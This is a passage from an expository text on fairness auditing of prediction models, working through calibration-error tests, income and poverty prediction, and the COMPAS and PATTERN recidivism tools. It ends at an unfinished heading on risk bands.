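Comparing every pair among 40 groups takes 780 tests, and a Bonferroni correction for so many would hide all but very large gaps. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, instead compares each group with people outside it, which takes 40 tests. It uses the permutation test of DiCiccio and colleagues, then applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni does and detects at least as many real differences.

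*meval* compares a group with people who differ from it on every characteristic that defines it, so it would compare Black women with men who aren't Black. This can miss large disparities. In the earlier example of intersecting groups, the model overpredicted the incomes of Black women and white men by $4,000 and underpredicted those of Black men and white women by the same amount. *meval* would find no difference for any of the four groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everyone else. Here, Black women's mean error would be about $5,300 above that of the rest.

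Both approaches test a single number per group, so errors can still cancel over the range of predictions. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid this by calculating a Kuiper statistic for each of up to 1,000 overlapping groups and reporting the largest. Their statistic adds up a group's own errors instead of a gap between two groups. Before taking the maximum, they divide each statistic by its expected noise and rescale it to match the figure for the whole population.

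They tested the measure on predictions of whether 134,094 California households owned a tablet computer. The groups, some very small, came from repeatedly splitting the households by characteristics such as county and number of children. Guy and colleagues then used isotonic regression to recalibrate the model:

| Kuiper statistic | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
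| Largest for any group, not adjusted for noise | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Largest for any group, adjusted for noise | 0.057 | 0.017 |

Without the adjustment, recalibration seems to make the worst group worse. Guy and colleagues attribute the high unadjusted values mainly to noise in the smallest groups. With the adjustment, the worst group's figure improves after recalibration, but at 0.017 it is more than four times the figure for the whole population. This suggests miscalibration in particular groups that the overall statistic does not show.

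The adjustment can hide small groups in a fairness audit because it scales each group's statistic roughly in proportion to the square root of the group's size. In a population of 100,000, a group of 100 people with a Kuiper statistic of 0.30 would count as about 0.01. If the whole population's statistic were 0.02, the small group wouldn't appear in the result. Guy and colleagues accept this because they expect developers to fix large problems first. An auditor trying to protect small groups should also report each group's own statistic and its noise level.

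*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) addresses the risk that a population total hides large errors in small groups. A bin that holds 0.1% of the population and has an average error of 0.2 adds only 0.0002 to the total. The paper therefore also reports the calibration error within each group, regardless of size, and takes the worst. This treats small and large groups equally but is affected by the noise that Guy and colleagues wanted to remove.

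All of these methods need a list of groups chosen in advance. One safe way to explore is to search half of the data for suspicious groups and test them on the other half. Another is to use a test designed for searching, such as the cumulative-sum test that *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses to audit skin cancer models. This test looks for miscalibration in any group in the data, without a preset list.

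*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a method that lets the auditor decide what to examine next based on the results so far. An ordinary test assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so checking the results every week and stopping at the first significant one raises the rate of false alarms. An anytime-valid test controls that rate no matter when the auditor stops. The paper's null hypothesis is that the model performs acceptably in every group above a minimum size. Rejecting it establishes that at least one group falls short, but may not identify which one.

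## Worked case: predicting income

Drawing error curves for several groups requires data on thousands of people, which US census surveys provide. The surveys also record income, race and sex, so fairness researchers have relied on them heavily. In most of this work, though, the model predicts only whether a person earns more than $50,000.

### The Adult data and their successor

That habit comes from Adult, a data set distributed by the machine learning repository of the University of California, Irvine. It describes 48,842 people by 14 attributes and labels each as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) count more than 300 fairness papers that use it. Adult's documentation mentions only a 1994 census database, so they matched its columns one by one against census files and traced it to the 1994 Current Population Survey. Their reconstruction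 restores the dollar incomes that Adult leaves out.

Ding and colleagues also built a replacement, ACSIncome, from the American Community Survey. The survey goes to about 3.5 million households a year, and federal law requires them to answer. The 2018 version of ACSIncome covers 1,664,500 people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income of at least $100. It has ten inputs, including age, race and sex, and keeps the $50,000 cutoff so it can stand in for Adult.

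Researchers can also drop the cutoff and predict income itself. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) does this, which gives a regression task with incomes from $104 to $1,423,000. In *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, Osei (2026) describes an easy mistake to make when retrieving the exact incomes. The software that prepares ACSIncome renumbers the rows, so incomes looked up in the original file by row number belong to other people. Osei noticed the error because income had almost no correlation with education or hours worked.

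### What the $50,000 cutoff hides

In 1994, far fewer Black people and women than white men earned over $50,000, which makes a model look good on both groups. Someone who guessed "under $50,000" for everybody would have been right about as often as the first row shows:

| | Everyone | Black people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share earning less than $50,000 | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Accuracy of a logistic regression on Adult | 85% | 91.4% | 92.7% |

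Ding and colleagues' regression is nine percentage points more accurate than the blanket guess overall, but less than four points more accurate for Black people and for women. Its higher accuracy for these groups comes mostly from where the cutoff is set.

A cutoff also ignores the size of an error. Suppose a model predicts income in dollars, and a prediction counts as correct if it falls on the same side of $50,000 as the person's income. Predicting $51,000 for someone who earns $49,000 then counts as a mistake, while predicting $120,000 for someone who earns $55,000 counts as correct.

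Models trained on Adult usually predict the probability of earning more than $50,000, and an auditor can draw signed error curves for that probability. But they test the model at only one point of the income distribution. For any income Y that can't be negative,

E[Y] = ∫ P(Y > c) dc

where c runs from zero upward. The average income is the area under a curve that shows what share of people earn more than each amount c, and a model trained with the cutoff estimates the height of this curve at $50,000 alone. Take people with a score of 0.3 in two groups, and suppose 30% of each group do earn more than $50,000. The other 70% average $30,000 in both groups. If the high earners average $60,000 in the first group and $90,000 in the second, the groups' mean incomes are $39,000 and $48,000. The score is perfectly calibrated for both, and the $9,000 difference doesn't show up anywhere.

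Ding and colleagues varied the income cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000 in their reconstructed data and trained a new model for each cutoff. Accuracy and the gaps between groups changed substantially. Equalizing the groups' rates of positive predictions reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. Using a series of cutoffs covers more of the income range, but each cutoff has its own model and scores, so the results don't form a single error curve.

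Even papers on fair regression have kept the cutoff. In *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) found no standard data set for fair regression and used Adult to predict the probability of a high income. They compared ordinary models with models adjusted towards statistical parity between men and women using Agarwal and colleagues' method. The average prediction changed little, but in some experiments at least one person's prediction rose by more than 100%. Wang and colleagues apply their method to income in California, but both papers measure fairness by comparing the groups' predictions, not their prediction errors.

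### Decisions based on predicted income

Osei's October 2026 study uses dollar incomes and examines what happens when somebody acts on the predictions. A decision-maker can fund 30% of a population and wants to fund the people with the highest incomes, but knows only each person's predicted income, f_i. Person i receives a share z_i of full funding, between 0 and 1. The decision-maker chooses the shares that maximize Σ f_i z_i within the budget.

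Osei measures fairness by the gap in benefit per head between Black people (B) and White people (W):

gap(v, z) = (1/n_B) Σ_B v_i z_i − (1/n_W) Σ_W v_i z_i

Here v is either the predicted or the true incomes, and n_B and n_W are the sizes of the whole groups, including people who receive nothing. A negative gap means that Black people benefit less. Counting a recipient's income as the benefit makes some sense for an investor whose return depends on it, but very little for an aid program. The fairness constraint requires gap(f, z) = 0, which has to use predictions because nobody knows the true incomes at the time.

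Osei's smallest example has one person from each group and enough money for one of them. Suppose the model predicts $60,000 for the White person and $40,000 for the Black person. The constraint gives them shares of 0.4 and 0.6, since 0.4 × $60,000 and 0.6 × $40,000 are both $24,000. Suppose the White person earns $60,000 but the Black person earns $30,000. The true benefits are then $24,000 and $18,000, a gap of −$6,000. The model overestimated the Black person's income by $10,000, and multiplying that error by the person's 0.6 share gives the size of the gap.

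#### Results in California and Texas

The California data contain 121,006 White people and 8,557 Black people. After Osei capped the top 1% of incomes, the mean income was $70,039 for White people and $50,985 for Black people. Osei trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the data, without using race as an input. On the other 30%, the model had an R² of 0.407 and a mean error of about $15.

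Without the constraint, the gap in true incomes was −$19,417. With it, the gap in predicted incomes was about zero, as required, but the gap in true incomes was −$6,910. Osei then repeated the whole procedure for ten random splits of the data, and did the same for Texas:

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| R² (one split) | 0.407 | 0.417 |
| True gap without the constraint | −$19,112 ± $872 | −$16,357 ± $826 |
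| True gap with the constraint | −$6,577 ± $738 | −$5,846 ± $431 |
| Share of the gap that remains | 34.4% ± 3.3% | 35.7% ± 1.8% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten splits. The splits reuse the same people, so these deviations understate how much the results would vary with a new sample. Still, the gap is much too large and too regular to be due to chance in one split.

The remaining gap is itself a measure of error. The formula for the gap is linear in v, so

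gap(f, z) − gap(Y, z) = gap(f − Y, z)

In the first California split, this is 0 − (−$6,910) = +$6,910. Recipients' errors, added up and divided by the size of their whole racial group, are $6,910 higher for Black people than for White people. The error per recipient is larger because only some members of each group receive money. If 40% of Black people received money and the errors for White recipients averaged zero, the model would overpredict Black recipients' incomes by $6,910/0.4, or about $17,300, on average.

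The mean error of $15 does not show this. Black people make up 6.6% of the two groups combined, so an average underprediction of about $500 for White people would cancel out an average overprediction of $7,000 for Black people.

Leaving race out of the inputs probably contributes to this error. The forest has to give the same prediction to a Black person and a White person whose other inputs match, even if their incomes differ on average. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reports a similar error in an audit of a lender. The paper's reconstruction of the lender's risk scores, which don't use race, tends to underestimate how often Black borrowers default.

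#### What curves by race would add

Osei concludes that even a reasonably accurate model can violate a fairness constraint it appears to satisfy, and that collecting more data doesn't help. The first conclusion is right, but the explanation for the violation is narrower than prediction error in general.

Osei proves that the best allocation funds each group's members in order of predicted income, with at most one person per group receiving a partial share. Who gets money therefore depends only on prediction and group. Let c_B and c_W be the lowest predictions that receive funding in each group. Apart from chance,

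gap(f − Y, z) = Σ w_B(v) b_B(v) − Σ w_W(v) b_W(v)

where the first sum covers predictions from c_B upward and the second covers those from c_W upward. These are the groups' signed error curves, weighted by composition. If the model is calibrated within groups, both curves are zero everywhere, and the true gap is zero on average however low R² is. So the −$6,910 is evidence that the forest is miscalibrated for at least one of the two groups.

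Osei's simulations have the same fault. They create predictions by adding random noise to true outcomes, which average 2.0 in one group and 1.4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.5, people with a prediction of 2.5 have an average outcome of 2.25 in the first group and 1.95 in the second. The model overpredicts for both groups, but by more than twice as much for the poorer one. The average gap stayed about the same when Osei increased the sample from 500 to 8,000 people, because a larger sample doesn't correct miscalibration.

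Osei doesn't report errors by race, and the single figure of −$6,910 fits several pairs of curves. The forest might overpredict Black people's incomes by a similar amount at every level, or be accurate up to $80,000 and far too high above that. It might also underpredict White people's incomes at the top. These possibilities would affect a decision-maker who can fund only 10% of people differently, because only errors at the highest predictions would matter. Anyone could calculate the gap for any budget from the two curves and the groups' compositions.

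The California data would support rough curves. The test set has about 2,570 Black people, or 257 in each of ten bins. If individual errors have a standard deviation of $50,000, each bin's average has a 95% interval of about ±$6,100. That is precise enough to detect an overprediction of $17,000 but not one of $5,000.

### Language models as income predictors

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) did publish curves by race in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, though for the $50,000 cutoff. They turned 160,000 ACSIncome records into short English descriptions that included race, and asked 17 language models whether each person's income was above or below $50,000. The score was the probability the model assigned to "above".

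The two worst models, versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B trained to follow instructions, scored Black people 0.17 and 0.13 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Most of the other models had no comparable gap, and some base models, which lack that training, scored Asian people lower.

The figures of 0.17 and 0.13 are horizontal distances. Cruz and colleagues put the score on the horizontal axis and the share of high earners on the vertical axis, then compared the scores of groups with equal shares. A signed error curve compares people with equal scores, which gives the vertical distance. If the share of high earners rises by only 0.05 when the score rises by 0.10, a horizontal gap of 0.17 is a vertical gap of 0.085. By either measure, these two models understated Black people's chances relative to Asian people's. Osei's forest overstated Black people's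 chances relative to White people's. The difference may arise because the language models were given each person's race and weighted it too heavily, whereas the forest couldn't use it, but neither study tests this.

For most of these models, overall calibration was a bigger problem than the gap between groups. Across ten bins, the average distance between score and actual share ranged from 0.14 to 0.63 for the language models. It was 0.00 to two decimal places for gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, trained on 1.5 million census records. Asking for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer often reduced this distance, from 0.24 to 0.05 in the case of GPT-4o mini.

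#### Newer models

These are 2024 models, and much stronger ones have replaced them. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on 32 tasks from US household surveys. One task is to predict a person's earnings two, four and ten years ahead. Across the tasks with numerical answers, Fable 5.1's absolute errors were 12.2% smaller than those of a forecast that repeats the household's last known value. Gradient-boosted trees trained on each task reduced the errors by 19%. The language models' predictions were systematically too high on some tasks and too low on others.

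This evaluation can't show whether the racial gaps of 2024 have disappeared. It uses at most 200 observations per task from each test set. If an eighth of those came from Black households, there would be only 25 to divide among ten bins, or two or three per bin. The underlying surveys have 21.7 million observations, so a larger run on one income task could produce usable curves.

Other recent studies change a person's identity and test whether the model's answer changes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) finds that language models recommend lower salaries for non-White job applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. *RupeeBias* (2026) tests nine models on economic questions from India with 87 identities, such as castes and religions. Changing only the identity shifted the models' figures by 20.2% on average.

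These differences are between predictions, and there are no true incomes to compare them with, so they don't show which group the model predicts less accurately. Equal predictions can even be less accurate than unequal ones. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) finds that when language models invent workers in 41 occupations, pay depends largely on the occupation, and the pay gap between men and women is smaller than in official statistics. Suppose men in an occupation earn $60,000 and women earn $54,000, and a model predicts $57,000 for both. It underestimates men's pay by $3,000 and overestimates women's by the same amount. That is a fault in a model meant to estimate what people earn now, but perhaps not in one meant to advise women on what salary to ask for.

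Curves by race can also miss errors that cancel among people of the same race with the same prediction. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) studied 12 language models on four benchmarks unrelated to income. The models were often overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others with the same score. In a simulated example with three clusters of inputs, such errors canceled, so the overall calibration curve looked almost perfect. The paper's method finds such clusters without needing a list of groups. It learns which inputs have similar errors and averages over those.

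### Predicting poverty and wealth

In many poorer countries, the government doesn't know what most households earn. These governments often use a proxy means test instead, which predicts a household's consumption from its housing, education and possessions. Households with low predictions receive benefits. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) cites average error rates for basic versions of these tests in nine African countries. The tests missed about 72% of poor households, and about 37% of the households they selected weren't poor.

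Rates like these can occur even when a model is calibrated. Suppose the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed, the poorest 20% of households count as poor, and a calibrated model has an R² of 0.5. The model's signed error curve is flat at zero, but its predictions are less spread out than actual consumption, so only 12% of households have a prediction below the poverty line. The test misses about 61% of the poor, and about 33% of the households it selects aren't poor.

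#### Reading a published plot

*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) plots this squeezing of predictions toward the middle. Its model uses satellite images to predict the wealth of African villages and neighborhoods, on an index based mainly on household possessions. The plot compares predicted with true wealth for places the model didn't see in training. A dashed diagonal marks perfect predictions, and an orange line shows the trend of the model's predictions.

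The horizontal axis shows true wealth, so each point on the orange line describes places that are equally rich, not places with the same prediction. Among the poorest places, at the left, the orange line is above the diagonal because the model overestimates their wealth. The average error is zero where the lines cross, although individual predictions there can still be far off. To the right of the crossing, the orange line is below the diagonal because the model underestimates the wealth of rich places. Plotted as signed error, the curve would start above zero on the left and end below zero on the right.

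Pettersson and colleagues describe the trend as a straight line, where the average prediction is k times true wealth plus a constant m. For illustration, take k = 0.7 and m = 12:

| True wealth | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 26 | 40 | 54 | 68 |
| Average error | +6 | 0 | −6 | −12 |

*Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021) reports the same pattern. As with property assessments, the slope alone doesn't show that the model is badly built. The plot also doesn't compare groups.

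The squeezing is harmful if researchers use the predictions to measure a program's effect. With k = 0.7, a program that raises wealth by 10 points appears to raise it by 7. Pettersson and colleagues correct this by subtracting m from each prediction and dividing by k. This works for average effects, but it magnifies the random error in each prediction, so it is a poor way to improve predictions for individual villages.

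#### Cities and the countryside

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, built wealth maps for ten countries and calculated errors separately for urban and rural areas. Place of residence isn't usually a protected characteristic, but they chose it partly because race, age and religion are often related to it.

The maps overpredicted rural wealth and underpredicted urban wealth. Aiken and colleagues suggest that this may just be a pull toward the national average, since cities are richer in all ten countries. It is still a fault, because a model that is calibrated within groups has a mean error of zero in each group. These maps pull the estimates for cities and villages toward each other because the images only partly distinguish the two and the model has no other information about which is which.

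The maps predict wealth fairly well, but much of their apparent accuracy may come from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones. The rank correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone.

Aiken and colleagues then simulated an aid program for the poorest 20% of areas. In eight countries, the rural share of the aid was one to five percentage points lower than it would have been with survey data. In the Philippines and the United States it was two to three points higher, apparently because the maps missed poor areas in cities that look prosperous from above. The errors in aid differed in direction even though the average prediction errors pointed the same way in all ten countries, because eligibility depends on predictions near the bottom of the range. Shifting every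 rural prediction down and every urban one up, so that each group's average was right, often brought the allocation closer to the correct one. But it increased rural aid everywhere, which can make the allocation less accurate in the Philippines and the United States.

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) similarly finds weaknesses in particular provinces that a national average would hide. It also shows that the choice of districts depends on how poverty is defined. The models were trained to predict an index of missing household assets, and only 17 of the 25 districts chosen using a separate poverty measure would also be chosen using that index.

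#### The lowest predictions

Poor households tend to get predictions that are too high, but when a household's prediction is very low, it can be too low. As with homes sorted by valuation, random errors push some predictions to the bottom of the range, so a plot of signed error against prediction can be negative at the left-hand end.

Yamin shows that the usual approach wastes money because it treats each prediction as exact and gives the most to the households with the largest predicted shortfalls, which partly reflect noise. Yamin's alternative first pulls each prediction toward more typical values, by an amount that depends on its precision, and then divides the budget. In simulations with survey data from nine African countries, this reached about 1.8 times as many poor people with the same predictions and budget.

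## Worked case: predicting recidivism

Researchers have seldom plotted errors in income predictions by race, but for years they have compared recidivism by race and risk score. A dispute over the risk tool COMPAS made the subject famous, and a US law requires regular checks of another tool, PATTERN. Both tools predict recorded events, mostly arrests, which are an imperfect sign of whether someone committed a crime. Below, "reoffending" means the recorded event.

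### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published data on people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014, including whether they reoffended within two years. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) analyzed the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in these data.

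ProPublica counted any COMPAS score above 4 as high risk. According to one of Chouldechova's regressions, about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend had a high score. Among those who reoffended, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend. This property is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica used logistic regression to compare defendants with equal scores and found COMPAS well calibrated.

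Chouldechova plotted the share of each group that reoffended at each of the ten scores. The bars for Black and white defendants are roughly level. COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, so subtracting outcomes from them makes no sense. The gap between two groups' signed error curves doesn't require it, though. At a given score v, the prediction is the same for both groups and cancels out:

b_B(v) − b_W(v) = (white reoffending rate at v) − (Black reoffending rate at v)

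If Black defendants reoffend less often than white defendants with the same score, the tool overpredicts their risk relative to white defendants.

Bars that look "roughly level" could still differ moderately. Each score has an average of 370 Black and 245 white defendants, so the difference between the two groups' bars has a 95% interval of about ±8 percentage points. The interval is wider at high scores, which fewer white defendants received. The plot therefore rules out a large gap at most scores, but not one as big as the gap later found in PATTERN. A regression that assumes the same gap at every score could detect a gap of about 2.5 points.

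### How both sides could be right

ProPublica sorted people by outcome, and its critics sorted them by prediction. As with incomes, the two comparisons normally conflict when the groups' averages differ. Take a perfectly calibrated tool with two scores, 0.3 (low risk) and 0.7 (high risk), and 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 420 | 210 |
| High score, don't reoffend | 180 | 90 |
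| Low score, reoffend | 120 | 210 |
| Low score, don't reoffend | 280 | 490 |
| Share of high scorers who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 180/460 = 39% | 90/580 = 16% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 120/540 = 22% | 210/420 = 50% |

People with a score of 0.7 are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. But more members of group A have that score, so more of A's non-reoffenders have it too.

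Chouldechova gives a formula that covers every case. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. A share p(1 − FNR) of the group is rated high risk and reoffends. For each of these people, (1 − PPV)/PPV others are rated high risk and don't reoffend. Multiplying the two and dividing by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives

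FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different reoffense rates (p), they can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the tool makes no false positives. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.04 and 0.64. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, mainly because Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate.

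Moving the cutoff doesn't remove the imbalance. Chouldechova also finds a large imbalance at a cutoff of 7, which some critics thought ProPublica should have used. Matching the false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal would mean rating around 70% of Black reoffenders as low risk.

The imbalance still has consequences for people who don't reoffend. Suppose judges add 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a high score. Non-reoffenders then serve an extra 12 × 0.45 = 5.4 months on average if they are Black and 12 × 0.23 = 2.8 months if they are white. Chouldechova checked whether more serious criminal records explain the difference. Among non-reoffenders, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the type of charge.

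Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity either. At a cutoff of zero, everyone is high risk, so the predictive values equal the two groups' recidivism rates, 51% and 39%. COMPAS has predictive parity only at cutoffs of 4 or more. A range of scores, like a wide bin, can hide a gap between groups or create one. This matters for PATTERN because federal prisons act on broad risk bands instead of exact scores.

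### PATTERN and earned time credits

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Department of Justice to build a risk assessment system for federal prisons and review it every year. The department's research agency publishes the reviews. The system, called PATTERN, consists of four tools, which predict general and violent recidivism separately for men and women. The general tools predict any return to federal custody or rearrest within three years of release, excluding minor traffic offenses.

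Each tool adds up points. On the general tool for men, being under 26 adds 35 points compared with being over 60, the longest criminal histories add 40, and completing 11 or more programs subtracts 12. The total ranges from −22 to 109. The tool classes men with 5 points or fewer as minimum risk, 6 to 39 as low, 40 to 54 as medium, and 55 or more as high. A prisoner's overall level is the higher of his general and violent levels.

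The bands affect how soon people leave prison. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), people without a disqualifying offense earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programs. Those at minimum or low risk earn another five days if their risk hasn't risen over two assessments. Over a year, they earn about 180 days instead of 120. A man who moves from 39 to 40 points on the general tool loses the extra 60 days. The institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes a larger loss, stating that the higher-risk group can't receive credits at all.

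Earning credits doesn't guarantee an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement. Congress's auditors studied 29,934 people who became eligible for such a move between March and December 2024. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026) reports the auditors' finding that, for 71% of them, the Federal Bureau of Prisons had not applied all their credits. In September 2026, the Bureau announced a new office to oversee the credits (Federal Bureau of Prisons, 2026).

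### Four regressions

The reviews test PATTERN for differential prediction, meaning that people from different groups with the same score have different average outcomes. The method comes from educational testing. In 1968 the psychologist T. Anne Cleary compared how well SAT scores predicted the grades of Black and white students at three colleges. She called a test biased against or in favor of a group if its predictions for that group were consistently too low or too high. She found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines at two colleges, but at the third the test overpredicted Black students' grades.

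Cleary predicted grades with straight lines. Reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome, so PATTERN's reviewers use logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). They fit four models, each to the same people. S is the PATTERN score, and c_g and d_g are zero for white people, the comparison group:

1. Group only: log odds = a + c_g
2. Score only: log odds = a + bS
3. Score and group: log odds = a + bS + c_g
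4. Score, group and their interaction: log odds = a + bS + c_g + d_g S

Model 1 measures the overall difference between groups, and Model 2 checks that the score predicts anything. In Model 3, c_g is the difference between people with the same score. Model 4 lets that difference change with the score. For men released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, the odds of reoffending compared with those of white men were:

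| | Model 1 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.85 | 0.98 |
| Hispanic | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Native American | 3.86 | 2.08 |
| Asian | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Black men's odds of recidivism were 85% higher than white men's overall, but about the same when their scores were equal. Hispanic men's odds were also higher than white men's overall but were lower at equal scores, so the tool overpredicted their risk relative to white men.

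A group that reoffends less than its scores predict is overpredicted. This direction is easy to get wrong, and one passage of the 2021 review reverses it, saying that a group with more reoffending at the same score is overpredicted. The review gives the correct direction a few lines later, and the 2024 review uses it throughout.

#### Parallel, converging and crossing lines

If d_g is zero, the groups' lines are parallel on the log-odds scale, and adding the same number of points to everyone in one group would make the lines coincide. If the lines converge, groups with the same score differ less in reoffending at one end of the scale than at the other. For example, Asian men released in fiscal 2019 reoffended 9, 13 and 10 percentage points less often than white men in the minimum, low and medium bands. In the high band, the rate was 80% for both groups, though only 76 Asian men were in it.

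When the lines cross, the tool overpredicts a group's risk at some scores and underpredicts it at others. Model 3 may then show no gap because these errors cancel out, so the reviewers also need Model 4.

Only nine of the 48 interactions in the 2021 review were statistically significant, and the National Institute of Justice calls those small because their odds ratios were mostly within about 0.02 of 1. But each ratio is for a one-point change in score, on a scale of more than 100 points. An interaction of 1.01 per point multiplies the odds ratio between groups by 1.6 over 50 points. At a score of zero, Native American men released in fiscal 2017 had odds of reoffending 4.7 times those of white men. The interaction was 0.98 per point, so the ratio falls to about 1.7 at a score of 50.

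The same review also converts the gaps into points, calculating that subtracting 13.5 points from Asian men's scores would put them on a par with white men's. That figure seems to come from c_g in Model 4, which measures the gap only at a score of zero. Model 3's average gap implies a correction of about 7 points. For groups with little interaction, the two methods give similar corrections.

Parallel lines on the log-odds scale are not parallel as probabilities. Suppose Black men's odds of reoffending are 0.71 times those of white men with the same score, as the 2024 review estimates for the general tool:

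| White men's rate at a given score | Black men's rate at that score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | 2.7 points |
| 30% | 23.3% | 6.7 points |
| 50% | 41.5% | 8.5 points |
| 70% | 62.4% | 7.6 points |
| 90% | 86.5% | 3.5 points |

The gap is widest in the middle because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to differ. In the 2021 review's plots, the groups' curves differ most at middling scores and little or not at all at the ends. Logistic regression produces much of this shape by itself, so the plots are weak evidence that the actual gap follows it. Comparing the groups' observed reoffending rates within narrow score ranges would be a better check.

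Whatever its source, the shape of the gap matters for the credits because the cutoff between low and medium risk lies in the middle of the score range. In the 2021 review's plot for women released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, the fitted rate at the cutoff of that time, 35 points, was 54% for white women and 44% for Black and Hispanic women. The gap averaged under six percentage points over all scores, little more than half the gap at the cutoff, where women's credits were most in doubt.

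### What the reviews found

The reviews express Model 3's results as average marginal effects. To calculate one, the reviewers predict everyone's risk twice, once as if they were white and once as if they belonged to the other group, keeping their scores the same. The effect is the average difference. Reversing its sign gives the overprediction relative to white people, in percentage points. These are the figures for the general tools by fiscal year of release:

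| | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +0.5 | +2.1 | +3.0 | +6.6 |
| Hispanic men | +2.1 | +3.6 | +3.2 | +4.3 |
| Asian men | +7.4 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +9.3 |
| Native American men | −13.7 | −15.3 | −14.1 | −12.5 |
| Black women | +5.8 | +7.1 | +6.4 | +7.9 |
| Hispanic women | +5.8 | +5.3 | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| Asian women | +9.2 | +4.0 | +3.8 | +9.9 |
| Native American women | −12.2 | −11.8 | −13.0 | −11.1 |

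All of these figures are statistically significant except the first for Black men and the last three for Asian women, of whom there were only 96 in the 2019 group. The tool's errors for Native Americans are larger and in the opposite direction. The 2021 review suggests that missing arrest records from tribal reservations may have made their criminal histories look shorter than they were.

The violent tool for men, by contrast, underpredicted Black men's risk relative to white men's by between four and five points in every one of these samples. Black men were rearrested less often overall than white men with the same scores, but more often for violence. So only one of the two tools that set Black men's PATTERN risk level overpredicts for them.

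For Black men, the general tool's overprediction grew from almost nothing to 6.6 points. The reviewers applied the same weights to every sample, after re-estimating them from corrected data on people released between 2009 and 2013. Between the first and last columns, however, the reoffending rate fell from 55% to 50% among Black men and rose from 40% to 43% among white men. The National Institute of Justice says that changing arrest rates may have contributed, but that they can't fully explain the gap for Black women, which already existed in the development data. It also warns that the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 could distort results for people released in fiscal 2020. The same warning applies to the 2019 group, since the three-year follow-up ran into 2022.

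The 2024 review covers 40,293 people released in fiscal 2019. It calls PATTERN a strong and valid predictor because the tools' AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.776. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. The general tool for men had an AUC of 0.80 among white men and 0.75 among Black men.

A high AUC within each group is not evidence against differential prediction. Adding 20 points to every Black man's score would move many Black men into a higher risk band, but it would not change the order of their scores, so their AUC would stay the same. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) conclude in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, as the official reviews did, that PATTERN predicts well in all five racial and ethnic groups but overpredicts for some and underpredicts for others. Labrecque and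 Hester also conducted those reviews, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

### What the risk bands hide

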